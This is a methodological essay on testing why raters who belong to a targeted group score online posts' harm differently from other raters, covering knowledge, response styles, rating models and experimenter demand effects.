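Testing the second prediction requires an experiment. Researchers write a short note explaining each phrase and show the notes to a random half of the unmatched raters. The other half read notes of the same length that don't explain the phrases. A note for the hometown post might explain that some anti-migrant groups use "recognizable" to mean "without migrants", and that residents' groups use the same word about buildings. Mentioning both uses avoids nudging raters toward a high rating.

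Signal detection can then show whether raters learned from the notes or just took them as a hint to flag more. In the example above, unmatched raters start by flagging 60% of harmful posts and 13% of look-alikes. If the notes bring them to 80% and 13%, they have learned to tell the posts apart. If the notes bring them to 80% and 30%, the gap between them and the matched raters in the second row of the table has closed, but only because they now flag more of everything. In a study that reported only average ratings, this could look like learning.

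Matched raters should read the notes too. If they already know what the phrases mean, their ratings should hardly change.

No published annotation study appears to have run this test in full. Suvarna and colleagues showed everyone more of the conversation around a post, but the added text didn't explain what the post meant, and disagreement grew for six of the eight groups.

Experiments that teach people history come closer to testing this. Nelson describes one in which some white participants read about real government abuses of Black Americans, including the Tuskegee syphilis study. Others read about scandals unrelated to race, such as Watergate, or read nothing. Those who had read about the racist abuses found a fictional new conspiracy against Black Americans more plausible. Learning about government wrongdoing in general, as the Watergate group did, did not have the same effect.

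In Bonam and colleagues' second study, white Americans who learned about the history of US housing policy acknowledged more systemic racism than a control group did. *Learning History, Facing Reality* (American Educator, 2021), by a co-author of the study, says they learned it from a radio interview about the government's part in creating segregated neighbourhoods. The interview had less effect on people who felt more positively about being white. These people may have learned just as much but resisted the conclusion.

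The article also describes a classroom demonstration. Many students think it far-fetched to call a 2008 *Vogue* cover of the basketball player LeBron James and the model Gisele Bündchen racist. Their teacher then shows them a 1917 army poster of a gorilla carrying off a white woman, and the complaint seems less far-fetched. The poster gives students information about what the cover may allude to, but it also makes the teacher's view fairly obvious.

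In all of these experiments, participants judged possible racism with no harmless look-alikes and no answer key, so a lower threshold for calling something racist could have produced the whole increase. Ratings can also change without new information. Nelson cites a 2004 study by Adams, Thomas and O'Brien in which white participants perceived more racism after an exercise that let them feel they were good people, and the difference between white and Black participants shrank or disappeared. Some of the white participants may have known enough all along but been reluctant to conclude that something was racist.

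### Paying raters to predict each other's answers

Another approach is to ask unmatched raters to predict how matched raters would score a post, and pay a bonus for accurate predictions. If people born in the country give the hometown post a 3 but correctly predict that migrants will give it a 4, they know how migrants react to it. Their lower rating must then have some other cause, such as different values or a different use of the scale.

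A failed prediction is harder to interpret. Someone who predicts a 3 may not know the coded meaning, or may know it but be wrong about how much migrants mind or which numbers they tend to choose. Combining the two tests helps distinguish these explanations, because if predictions improve after raters read the notes, the raters probably hadn't known the meaning.

Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) asked for such predictions, though between political groups, in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*. Democrats, Republicans and independents in the United States rated how offensive they found YouTube comments on news videos, and predicted how offensive each of the other groups would find them. At least six people from each group rated each comment. The table compares the groups' majority verdicts on 1,110 comments about general news, using Cohen's kappa,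 which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete.

| Predictors and the group they predicted | Predictors' own verdicts compared with that group's | Predictions compared with that group's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats, for Republicans | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Independents, for Republicans | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Republicans, for Democrats | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Independents, for Democrats | 0.43 | 0.46 |
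| Republicans, for independents | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Democrats, for independents | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Predictors gained little accuracy from trying to judge comments as another group would. In two of the six cases, they would have done slightly better by submitting their own opinions. They had little reason to try hard, because they earned 10 cents per comment whether or not they were right. The study also doesn't report how well a second panel of Republicans would have matched the first, and no one can predict a small panel's ratings very accurately when its members disagree.

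Outsiders can also agree with one another and be wrong. On 600 comments mentioning abortion, Republicans and independents largely agreed about what would offend Democrats (0.57), but their predictions matched the Democrats' verdicts no better than chance (−0.05 and 0.00). The Democrats' verdicts had almost no relation to anyone else's on these comments, so noisy ratings may partly explain this. Still, a developer shouldn't take agreement among unmatched raters as a sign that those raters understand the target group.

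A shared stereotype may be one reason for such a consensus. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, reanalysed the data and found that Republicans agreed with each other more when predicting other groups' reactions than when reporting their own. Pandita and colleagues also suggest that if one group can reliably predict another's ratings, a developer can recruit fewer people from the second group.

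To use predictions as a test of knowledge, researchers should collect raters' own answers first, so that thinking about the other group doesn't change those answers. They should then pay for each prediction according to how close it is to the matched raters' average. Matched raters need to make predictions too. If migrants' guesses about other migrants are off by 0.6 points on average and other people's guesses are off by 0.7, being a migrant gives hardly any insight into how other migrants will respond.

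### When differences in belief look like differences in knowledge

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) is an early and influential study of how raters' beliefs affect toxicity ratings. In it, 641 Americans rated 15 posts and then answered questions about their attitudes. Five of the posts were anti-Black, and their meaning was plain. In one, for instance, the writer didn't like Black doctors and called it a preference.

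| Rater's trait | Association with rating anti-Black posts as offensive | Association with rating them as racist |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Support for free speech, even if offensive | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |

The figures are correlations, which run from −1 to 1, and squaring one gives the share of variation it accounts for. Racist beliefs went with about 26% of the variation in offensiveness ratings. The rater's race mattered much less, at about 1%, or 2% if there had been as many Black raters as white ones. Black raters gave the posts an average offensiveness score of 3.85 out of 5 and white raters 3.59, and their ratings of how racist the posts were did not differ significantly.

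A second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, found associations in the same direction. Raters' beliefs about race and speech can therefore affect their ratings even when the raters don't need any hidden meaning explained. If Black and white raters in another pool differ in those beliefs, matched and unmatched raters will give different ratings even if they know the same things.

Belief and knowledge are hard to separate, however. Sap and colleagues' measure of racist beliefs covers resentment of minorities but also denial that racial inequality exists, which is partly a factual error. Someone may score high on it because they have never learned the facts. Raters also answered the belief questions after scoring the posts, and some may have tried to make their answers consistent with their scores.

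The study also shows a weakness in d′. Raters with more racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic and more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. Five of the 15 posts were in this dialect, and none of the five contained anything hateful. If a researcher treated the anti-Black posts as the harmful items and the dialect posts as the look-alikes, these raters would have a low d′. That score wouldn't show that they only lacked information, because explaining what the posts meant might not change any of their ratings.

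Researchers can guard against this mistake by asking about meaning and harm separately. For each post, raters first say what they think the author meant, and later how harmful they find it. The researchers check the first answer against the answer key, then compare the harm ratings of matched and unmatched raters who understood the post. If migrants give the hometown post a 4 and other people who recognised the coded meaning give it a 3, the remaining gap comes from something other than knowing its meaning.

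## Testing whether matched raters use the scale differently

If matched raters score harm differently from unmatched raters because they use the scale differently, the same difference should appear when they judge posts about other groups or about no group.

### Severity, extreme responding and yes-saying

Severity raises all of a rater's harm ratings. Extreme responding pushes ratings towards both ends of the scale, raising scores for very harmful posts and lowering them for mild ones. Yes-saying, or acquiescence, is a tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. It raises harm ratings if the question is "Is this post hateful?" and lowers them if the question is "Is this post acceptable?" It should matter less on a scale from "not harmful" to "clearly harmful", which doesn't ask raters to agree with anything.

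Raters can differ widely in severity. In *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* (Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues, 2026), ten people labeled the same 3,000 social media comments on immigration as racist or not. One person flagged 379 comments and another flagged 1,575. The raters also differed in which comments they judged more racist. The researchers' model sorted them into two clusters and gave every comment a racism score for each cluster, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.60. If the raters had differed only in severity, they would all have ranked the comments in much the same order.

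### Response styles in surveys

In *Yea-saying, Nay-saying, and Going to Extremes*, Bachman and O'Malley (1984) compared the answers of Black and white Americans aged 15 to 23 in three national surveys. Black respondents chose the extreme options more often, particularly at the "agree" end of agree–disagree scales. These habits were about as stable over time as scores on common personality measures. People of both races agreed more readily if they lived in the South, especially outside metropolitan areas, but controlling for geography did little to reduce the racial difference.

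Response styles can distort comparisons of group averages. For example, Black respondents often score higher than white respondents on questions about self-esteem. *The Impacts of Response Styles on Black-White Differences in Self-Esteem*, which draws on half a dozen large surveys of young people, suggests that response styles account for at least part of that gap.

Fairly weak habits in how raters use the scale could also produce the small gaps typical of annotation studies. On a five-point scale, a group's average rises by 0.1 if one rater in ten chooses 5 instead of 4. A gap of a full point is much harder to explain this way, because it would take the equivalent of every rater moving up a step.

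Batchelor and Miao (2016) later combined the results of earlier studies in *Extreme Response Style* to examine how extreme responding relates to race, age, gender, education and intelligence. This complicates the racial comparison because matched and unmatched raters who differ in education may use the scale differently for reasons unrelated to group membership.

Bachman and O'Malley measured response style by counting extreme answers, but someone who often chooses "strongly agree" may simply have strong opinions. NSSE (2017), the team behind a large survey of college students, warns that a difference between two groups' scores can reflect both a real difference in their views and a difference in response style.

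A developer needs to measure response styles among its own raters rather than assume that a certain group favours the ends of the scale. One way is to ask raters about many unrelated subjects, using statements worded in both directions. A rater who agrees both that a post is harmful and that it is harmless is probably saying yes out of habit.

### Subtracting the gap on other content

In simple cases, subtracting the gap on other content from the matching gap removes general differences in scale use. Suppose that the same people give these average ratings:

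| | Posts about the matched raters' group | Posts about other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Matched raters | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Unmatched raters | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Gap | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The matched raters score posts about other groups 0.2 points higher, so they seem to be slightly more severe in general. If that also holds for posts about their own group, only 0.3 of the 0.5 points is specific to the match. This calculation, a *difference in differences*, doesn't show whether the 0.3 comes from knowledge, values or pressure to give a certain answer. It also doesn't show that the 0.2 is only a habit, since the matched raters may sincerely believe that more kinds of speech are harmful.

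The test fails if a response style affects the two sets of posts by different amounts. Suppose everyone judges the posts alike, but matched raters give scores 50% further from the scale's midpoint of 3. If unmatched raters give posts about the group an average of 4.0, matched raters give them 4.5. Posts about other groups may be milder, averaging 3.2 from unmatched raters and 3.3 from matched raters. The gap between raters is then 0.5 for posts about the group and 0.1 for the others. The difference of 0.4 points seems specific to the match but comes entirely from extreme responding.

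To prevent this mistake, researchers can pair each post about the group with a post about another group that is equally hostile, as judged by separate raters. They should also include mild posts about the group. Matched raters should score these mild posts lower than unmatched raters do if they favor the ends of the scale, and higher if they are more severe.

The scale's upper limit causes a different problem. If unmatched raters give open slurs about the group an average of 4.9 out of 5, matched raters can exceed them by at most 0.1. Subtracting the general gap of 0.2 then leaves at most −0.1, as if matching made raters more lenient. If the comparison posts are instead the ones near the top of the scale, they show almost no general gap, and matched raters' general tendency to rate more harshly looks like an effect of matching.

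Researchers also need to check whom the comparison posts are about. If Black and white raters judge posts about Black people and posts about white people, each group of raters is matched to one of the two sets of posts, so the result combines the effect of matching for Black raters with the effect for white raters. Using comparison posts about a third group avoids this, because neither group of raters is matched to them.

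Finally, the difference between two gaps is less certain than either gap alone. If the four averages in the table were independent and each had a standard error of 0.1, the difference in differences would have a standard error of 0.2, and an estimate of 0.3 points would not be statistically significant. Having the same people rate both sets of posts reduces this uncertainty, because each person's severity then largely cancels out.

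### Estimating each rater's severity

On a large project, most raters see different posts. A rater with a high average harm rating may be severe or may have received worse posts. A *many-facet Rasch model* separates these possibilities by using the posts that raters have in common. If Ana and Ben rate some of the same posts, and Ben and Carla both rate some others, the model can compare Ana with Carla through Ben.

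The model predicts which of two neighbouring points on the scale a rater will choose, such as 4 rather than 3:

log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = *h* + *s* − *d* − *t*ₖ

- *P*ₖ is the probability that the rater chooses point *k*, and *P*ₖ₋₁ is the probability of the point below it.
- *h* is how harmful the post is.
- *s* is the rater's severity.
- *d* is the difficulty of the question. Raters give fewer high scores when asked whether a post supports genocide than when asked whether it is disrespectful.
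- *t*ₖ is the difficulty of moving up to point *k* from the point below.

A rater is more likely to choose the higher point if the post is more harmful or the rater is more severe, and less likely if the question or the step is harder. When the right-hand side equals 0, the rater is equally likely to choose 3 or 4. A rater whose severity is 0.7 higher is then about twice as likely to choose 4 as 3.

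*Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) applied this model to the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which Giorgi and colleagues also analysed. The paper's formula subtracts severity, which it defines as a reluctance to give high ratings. About 10,000 raters had answered ten questions about social media comments, including questions on insult, dehumanisation and violence.

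The researchers estimated each rater's severity separately for comments about Black people and comments about white people. For the 4,276 Black and white raters who had judged both kinds, they then subtracted one estimate from the other, which removes the rater's general severity. For the median Black rater, the odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring ratings were 1.42 times as high for a comment about Black people as for an equally hateful comment about white people. The ratio was 0.97 for the median white rater.

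Individual results varied widely in both groups, partly because there was little data on each person. The corpus had 7,333 ratings of comments about white people, an average of fewer than two for each of the 4,276 raters. The difference between the two kinds of comment also varied with raters' politics, religion, gender and sexual orientation. These traits correlated only weakly with being Black, so they probably don't explain the racial difference.

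Sachdeva and colleagues then extended the model to eight racial groups, adding a term for every combination of the rater's group and the group the comment was about. Raters from most groups had higher odds of giving high ratings to comments about their own group. The effect was statistically significant for white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters, but not for Latinx raters, despite plenty of data.

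Because the model adjusts for each rater's severity, general severity can't explain these results. Extreme responding, or favouring both ends of the scale, is harder to rule out, since the model assumes that the steps between points are equally difficult for everyone. If Black raters responded this way and comments about Black people were more hateful than comments about white people, the habit could look like an effect of matching. But it would be a surprising coincidence for this to happen in four groups.

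The raters themselves identified whom each comment targeted, and they agreed only moderately, which may also have distorted the results. Sachdeva and colleagues attribute the differences partly to lived experience. The added terms can't confirm this, because they would be just as large if raters felt more strongly about their own group or thought the researchers expected them to object.

### Giving everyone the same reference cases

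An *anchoring vignette* is a short description of an invented case that everyone rates on the same scale as the real items. If two groups rate the same vignette differently, researchers can use the difference to adjust the groups' other ratings.

Mayer, Elliott and colleagues (2016), in *Less use of extreme response options by Asians to standardized care scenarios*, did something similar for CAHPS, a set of US surveys in which patients rate their health care. Asian respondents used the extreme options less when rating standardised descriptions of care. Everyone judged the same descriptions, so differences in their own care could not directly produce this result. The researchers concluded that scale use may explain some of the racial and ethnic differences in CAHPS scores.

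For harm ratings, the vignettes could describe an insult about a stranger's cooking and a threat to damage a neighbour's car. Suppose that migrants and people born in the country give these ratings:

| | People born in the country | Migrants |
|---|---|---|
| Insult about cooking | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Threat to a car | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Hometown post | 3.0 | 4.0 |

People born in the country rate the hometown post halfway between the two vignettes. Migrants rate it three-quarters of the way from the lower vignette to the higher one, which corresponds to 3.5 on the scale as people born in the country use it. Differences in scale use therefore account for half of the one-point gap between the groups.

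This adjustment works only if both groups understand the vignettes in the same way, and each group uses the scale the same way for vignettes as for real posts. A vignette about migrants might reintroduce the differences in knowledge it was meant to avoid, while one about cooking may be too unlike the real posts for raters to use the scale as they do for those posts. Migrants may also rate the threat at 4.5 because they think threats are worse, in which case the adjustment would remove a real difference of opinion.

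### Checking whether questions work the same way

When raters answer several questions about each post, researchers can test for *measurement invariance*, which means that the questions work in the same way for both groups. The usual model treats each answer as a starting level (the intercept), plus the rater's underlying judgement multiplied by a number called the loading, plus random error. The test adds one requirement at a time:

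1. **Configural invariance:** the same questions go together in both groups.
2. **Weak invariance:** the loadings are also equal, so answers rise at the same rate as the underlying judgement becomes harsher.
3. **Strong invariance:** the intercepts are also equal, so people with the same underlying judgement give the same average answers, whichever group they belong to.
4. **Strict invariance:** the random errors also vary by the same amount.

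Comparing the two groups' average judgements requires strong invariance. If matched raters tend to say yes, the third step should reveal it, provided some questions are reverse-worded, such as whether a post is respectful. But the test can't detect a habit that affects every question equally. If matched raters add half a point to every harm rating, the difference appears in the model as harsher underlying judgement, and the questions still pass the test.

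Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, tested invariance among 170 raters of hate speech, grouped by age and personality rather than by whether they were matched to the target. Older and younger raters met the first three requirements and failed only the fourth. Sang and Stanton interpret this as evidence that the age groups hold different beliefs about the content, but failing only the fourth requirement means just that one group's answers scattered more than the other's. The evidence is also limited, because the older group had only 27 raters and the study used one hateful post and one neutral one.

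A failed test doesn't identify the cause either. In *The effect of extreme response and non-extreme response styles*, Liu, Harbaugh and colleagues simulated survey answers with and without response styles and found that the styles interfered with invariance tests. A question may therefore fail because one group favours the ends of the scale, even if both groups understand it the same way.

### Harm to oneself and harm to others

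Another approach is to ask each rater two questions about the same item on the same scale. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Whose View of Safety?* for DIVE, a dataset of harm ratings for 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt. They recruited 637 raters in the United States and Britain, spread about evenly over 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. Each rater judged about 50 images from 0 to 4, answering both "How harmful do you find this?" and "How harmful would others find this?" The researchers call these harm to self and harm to others, although raters answer the second question by predicting other people's judgments.

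| Raters | Average harm to self | Average harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| *Gap* | *0.43* | *0.20* |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| *Gap* | *0.23* | *0.09* |

The chance that a Black rater gave a higher score than a white rater was 0.57 for harm to self and 0.53 for harm to others, where 0.5 means no difference. For women compared with men, the chance fell from 0.55 to 0.52.

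If Black and white raters differed only in how they used the scale, the gap between them should be about the same on both questions, because the same people rated the same images on the same scale. Instead, the gap fell by about half from one question to the other. A habit that added the same amount to both answers could explain at most 0.20 of the 0.43 points. That limit may be too low, because Black raters may have expected other people to be less bothered by the images, which would have hidden part of the habit's effect.

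Crowding at the bottom of the scale doesn't easily explain the narrowing. Crowding usually makes gaps smaller, but the gap was larger for harm to self, where raters chose "not at all harmful" considerably more often. The narrowing is easier to explain if Black and white raters reacted differently to the images but had similar ideas about how most people would react. It doesn't rule out severity in a broader sense, because a rater who sincerely finds many things harmful may still predict correctly that others will not.

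Rastogi and colleagues also simulated small panels of raters and counted the images that one group would probably flag and everyone else would not. Panels of Latinx raters flagged more than 20 extra images involving bias but did not stand out on violent or sexually explicit ones. If Latinx raters were more severe in general, they should have flagged extra images in all three categories, unless few of the violent and explicit images were borderline.

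### Removing images of the rater's own group

DIVE compares groups across all the images, so its gaps are not between matched and unmatched raters. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) used the same ratings to test whether images of the raters' own groups accounted for some of the gaps. They measured how much higher each group scored harm to others than harm to self. This difference was smaller for women than for men, and smaller for raters of colour than for white raters.

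If women reacted more strongly to images of women, removing those images should have made women's answers more like men's. Wang and colleagues removed 350 images that were sexual or related to gender, and the difference between women's and men's rises hardly changed (0.155 before, 0.140 after). To compare raters of colour with white raters, they removed 200 images related to race or nationality, and the difference in rises again hardly changed (0.071 before, 0.074 after).

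Comparing the full set with most of itself doesn't seem to have hidden a large contrast between the removed images and the rest. If the figure for all the images is roughly an average of its parts, the difference between women and men was about 0.18 on the removed images and 0.14 on the rest. The difference by race was about 0.06 and 0.07, respectively.

Wang and colleagues conclude that images of women did not drive women's higher harm ratings. Their test doesn't fully support this, because it used the rise from one question to the other, not the ratings themselves. If women had scored images of women one point higher on both questions, the rise would have been the same. The racial comparison is also imprecise, because it combined all raters of colour and removed images related to any race or nationality. An image of a Japanese woman therefore counted as a depiction of a Black rater's own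 identity. A more direct test would compare Black and white raters' scores on images of Black people with their scores on equally harmful images of other people.

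## Testing whether raters give the answer they think is expected

Pressure to give an expected answer can raise the ratings of migrants who think the requester hopes to hear about harm, and of other people who fear seeming prejudiced. But a migrant may also give a lower rating to avoid confirming the stereotype that migrants take offence easily, and someone born in the country may hesitate to report harm after reading that members of the group are the best judges, as the *STAR* instructions put it.

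To find out whether any of this happens, researchers have to change the pressure and see whether the ratings move.

### Cues in an online task

Online raters have no interviewer to be polite to, but they still have reasons to work out what the requester wants. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, point out that workers on platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk worry about losing payment for poor work. These workers also need a high approval rate to stay eligible for new tasks.

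Raters who answer a question about migration and then see ten posts about migrants can guess why the requester asked. Munir and colleagues reduced this problem by using background data that the recruitment platform Prolific already held to select raters. They also asked the control group, which had no conversation with the chatbot, about its connection to the topic only after it had rated the posts.

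Both groups still had other cues about which answer was expected. Raters had to explain each rating in at least 50 words, which may be easier when calling an ordinary-looking sentence harmful than when calling it harmless. They also scored how relevant each post felt to their identity or experience, so after the first post they could infer that identity ought to matter for the other nine. These requirements can't explain a difference between the two groups, but they may have changed the ratings in both.

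### Private and spoken answers in the 2008 election study

In the 2008 American National Election Study, white respondents rated how hardworking and how intelligent they thought different racial groups were, once privately and once aloud. Before the election, they heard the questions through headphones and typed their answers on a laptop, out of the interviewer's sight. After the election, an interviewer asked the same questions and they answered aloud. *The Impact of Social Desirability Pressures on Whites' Endorsement of Racial Stereotypes* compares the two sets of answers from 1,009 people, converted to a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is more favourable.

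| | Private, before the election | Aloud, after the election |
|---|---|---|
| Black people, hardworking | 0.490 | 0.527 |
| White people, hardworking | 0.638 | 0.662 |
| Black people, intelligent | 0.546 | 0.568 |
| White people, intelligent | 0.689 | 0.685 |
| Respondents who rated white people as more hardworking than Black people | 49.3% | 45.0% |
| Respondents who rated white people as more intelligent than Black people | 44.0% | 39.7% |

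The largest difference in average ratings, 0.037, is only about a fifth of a point on respondents' seven-point scale. Even when answering aloud, 45% of people told an interviewer that white people were more hardworking.

Even these small differences may not be due to privacy, because everyone answered privately first and aloud weeks or months later. In between, the country elected its first Black president. To estimate how much opinions had changed regardless of privacy, the researchers used an online survey of 12,871 white Americans who answered privately both before and after the election. The share who rated white people as more hardworking fell by 3.4 percentage points, and the share who rated them as more intelligent fell by 1.8 points. Subtracting these figures from the declines in the election study leaves about 0.9 and 2.4 points that could be due to privacy. The subtraction is rough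 because the online survey used a 101-point scale.

Private answers may also have been less careful. When people answered privately, 42% rated Black and white people as equally hardworking, compared with 52% when they answered aloud. Ratings favouring each race were more common in private, with a slightly larger increase in those favouring Black people. Careless typing would produce this pattern, but so would reluctance to tell an interviewer that races differ at all. The answers people gave aloud were also more closely related to how they felt about having a Black president, which would be surprising if the private answers were more honest and just as careful.

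A test of whether privacy changes ratings can avoid the problem of time by randomly assigning raters to more or less private conditions. A requester might tell half of them that a computer will average their ratings with other people's before anyone looks, and tell the other half that a researcher will read each rating next to their profile. If people born in the country rate the hometown post lower in the more private condition, they probably raise their ratings when they expect someone to see them. To check for carelessness, the requester can include some posts with obvious answers.

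Privacy can't remove all pressure, though. Hanmer and colleagues' experiment on false claims of voting suggested that people may want to live up to their own idea of themselves even when nobody is watching.

### List experiments and randomised response

Survey researchers have other ways to let people express an opinion without revealing it to anyone. EGAP's methods guide *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* includes two, list experiments and randomised response.

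In a *list experiment*, also called the item count technique, respondents say how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. Suppose a researcher suspects that some migrants privately find the hometown post harmless but are reluctant to say so. A random half of the migrants see four statements about everyday matters, such as whether they own a bicycle. The other half see the same four plus "I don't find this post harmful." If the first half count 1.8 true statements on average and the second half count 2.2, then about 40% of migrants find the post harmless. If only 25% say so when the researcher asks directly, another 15% may hold that opinion but feel pressure not to share it.

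This protection makes the estimate much less precise. With 500 migrants in each half and a standard deviation of 1 in their counts, the 40% estimate has a margin of error of about 12 points, so 1,000 people are barely enough to detect the hidden 15% on a single post. The protection also fails for anyone to whom all five statements apply, because a count of five reveals every answer.

*Randomised response* hides each answer behind chance. In one version, the researcher asks "Do you find this post harmless?" and each rater privately rolls a die. Raters who roll a 1 must answer "yes", those who roll a 6 must answer "no", and everyone else answers honestly. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is an opinion or a roll of the die, but the researcher knows that the die forces one answer in six to be "yes" and leaves two-thirds of the answers honest. If 40% of all the answers are "yes", the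 share of raters who find the post harmless is:

(40% − 16.7%) / 66.7% = 35%

The margin of error is about one and a half times that of a direct question, which is smaller than in the list experiment. But raters must understand and follow the rules. A wary rater may answer "no" whatever the die shows, and an online requester can't check.

Both methods estimate how many people in a group hold an opinion. Neither gives a rating from each person, so they can't supply the labels for training a content filter. A developer could use them on a few important posts, asking matched and unmatched raters separately, to check whether raters hold back their opinions when asked directly. If the estimates differed from the direct answers, that would show that people were holding back, but it wouldn't show what they feared.

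### Changing the requester's name or the stated purpose

Researchers can easily vary a requester's apparent identity online. In *Investigator Characteristics and Respondent Behavior in Online Surveys*, White, Strezhnev and colleagues (2018) used names that suggested a Black or white, male or female researcher. Mechanical Turk workers saw the name in the study's advertisement and on the consent form, and the researchers found no significant difference in their responses.

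A name on a consent form is a weak cue that many people probably never notice. In Conrad and colleagues' survey, animated faces that stayed on screen and asked the questions did change some answers. To run a fair test with harm ratings, a requester should therefore reveal the name or photograph only after raters accept the job, then keep it visible throughout the task.

Requesters can also vary what raters know about why they were chosen. For example, a developer could use existing platform data to recruit migrants, then tell a random half that it chose them because they had migrated. If the informed half rate the posts as more harmful, being told the reason has affected their ratings. They may have felt pressure to give the expected answer, but the message may also have reminded them of relevant experiences. Hiding the reason from everyone reduces the pressure but doesn't measure it, and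 some raters will still guess the reason from the posts.

A more direct approach is to hint at a particular answer and see how much people's answers shift toward it. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) did this with 11 standard tasks from experimental economics. Some participants received a hint in one direction and others in the opposite direction. If ordinary cues are weaker than these deliberate hints, the answer people would give without any cue should lie between the two groups' answers.

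In one task, the dictator game, people decide how much of a sum of money to give to someone else. The researchers told some participants that they expected people with these instructions to give more than they normally would, and told others that they expected them to give less. The average share given away ranged from 32% to 38%. The range was wider, from 25% to 43%, when participants read that giving less or more would do the researchers a favour. (The blog post World Bank's *More experimenter demand effects* quotes the wording of both kinds of hint, which would be easy to adapt for raters.)

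Researchers collecting harm ratings could tell some raters, "We expect people like you to find these posts more harmful than others do," and tell the rest that they expect the opposite. If migrants average 4.1 with one hint and 3.9 with the other, a one-point gap between them and people born in the country is unlikely to come mainly from migrants trying to please the researchers. People born in the country would need to get both hints too, because they may be the ones changing their ratings to please the researchers.

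Asking raters afterwards whether they felt pressure is less reliable. In *The good-subject effect* (2008), participants tended to confirm the hypothesis, and this tendency depended partly on their attitude to the experiment or experimenter. Questions meant to uncover their suspicions seemed to miss some of what they knew.

### How much hints usually matter

Most online experiments suggest that hints about the expected answer have modest effects. The milder hints in de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth's tasks changed answers by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. Mummolo and Peterson repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them what the researchers expected to find. On average, this did not change the results, even when the researchers offered money for the expected answer. de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the evidence in *How Serious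 Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that the potential impact is limited.

Some of these null results may mean only that participants weren't paying attention and missed the hint in the instructions, an explanation raised in the blog post *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019). But inattention doesn't explain the results in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025), which covers 2,254 people on Prolific. Learning the hypothesis changed what these participants believed the researchers were looking for, so they had evidently read it, but it did not change their answers about a moral dilemma or their attitudes towards a group.

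*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 results from 52 studies and shows that the effect of hinting at the expected answer varies widely. Hints moved answers in the expected direction by 0.21 standard deviations on average, but the predicted range for a new result ran from 0.46 in the opposite direction to 0.89 in the expected one.

These findings make pressure to give the expected answer a less likely explanation for a large gap, but they don't rule it out for harm ratings. Mummolo and Peterson tested whether hints changed the difference between two experimental conditions, so their test would not have detected a hint that raised everyone's answers equally. They also distinguish helping a researcher confirm a hypothesis from social desirability, which leads people to give respectable answers whatever the researcher expects. And a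 migrant who learns that her judgment will represent other migrants may care more about the answer than someone who has only read a hypothesis.

### A conversation before rating

*Activating the Annotator* by Munir and colleagues is unusually relevant because it varied both who the raters were and what happened before they rated. Its 104 raters lived in the United States and Canada, and half had relevant experience, such as belonging to a minority religion. Each rated ten posts about immigration, religion or gender.

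Of the 52 people in each half, 30 had a conversation first:

1. They described their connection to the topic.
2. They read a short scene, such as a town hall meeting about housing for migrants, which did not take sides.
3. A chatbot asked up to five questions about their own lives, covering matters such as where they grew up, their work and their experiences of race or disability.
4. A language model turned the conversation into a first-person account, which stayed available while they rated the posts.

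The other 22 in each half went straight to the ratings, and their introduction to the study didn't mention lived experience.

| Average harm rating | After a conversation | No conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant experience | 3.16 | 2.88 |
| No relevant experience | 3.08 | 2.68 |
| All raters | 3.12 | 2.78 |

Raters who had the conversation gave ratings that were 0.34 points higher on average (p = 0.029), and 25 of the 30 posts received higher ratings. A randomly chosen rater who had the conversation had about a 62% chance of giving a higher average rating than one who did not, or a difference of roughly 0.45 standard deviations. This is larger than the average effect of a hint but well within the range in the meta-analysis, so pressure alone could have produced the whole increase.

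The study detected no difference in harm ratings between people with and without relevant experience, but it was too small to rule out a difference of the usual size. The reported effect suggests that raters' averages had a standard deviation of about 0.75 points. With 52 people in each group, that gives a margin of error of about 0.3 points for the gap. The observed gap of 0.13 could easily have come from a true gap of 0.4 or from no gap.

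Of the 104 raters, 56 rated the posts about immigration, so religion and gender each had only six people per combination of experience and conversation. Munir and colleagues were also still adjusting the chatbot while they collected the immigration ratings. Seven of the people recruited for having no relevant experience later said they had some, which may have narrowed the gap further.

### Whether falling agreement rules out pressure

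Munir and colleagues argue that pressure did not cause the higher ratings. They reason that a conversation that pushed raters towards one expected answer would have made them agree more, but agreement fell. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.111 without the conversation and 0.066 with it, both close to chance level. Ratings of each post were also spread more evenly across the five-point scale with the conversation.

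This would follow if everyone felt the same pressure and ended up at the same rating, but the effect of pressure on agreement depends on who feels it and where they start. Suppose ten raters would all give the hometown post a 3. After the conversation, five of them suspect that the researchers want to hear about harm and switch to 4. The average rises to 3.5 and agreement falls, although nobody has learned or remembered anything. If the same five had started at 2 and moved to 3, where the others were, agreement would have risen.

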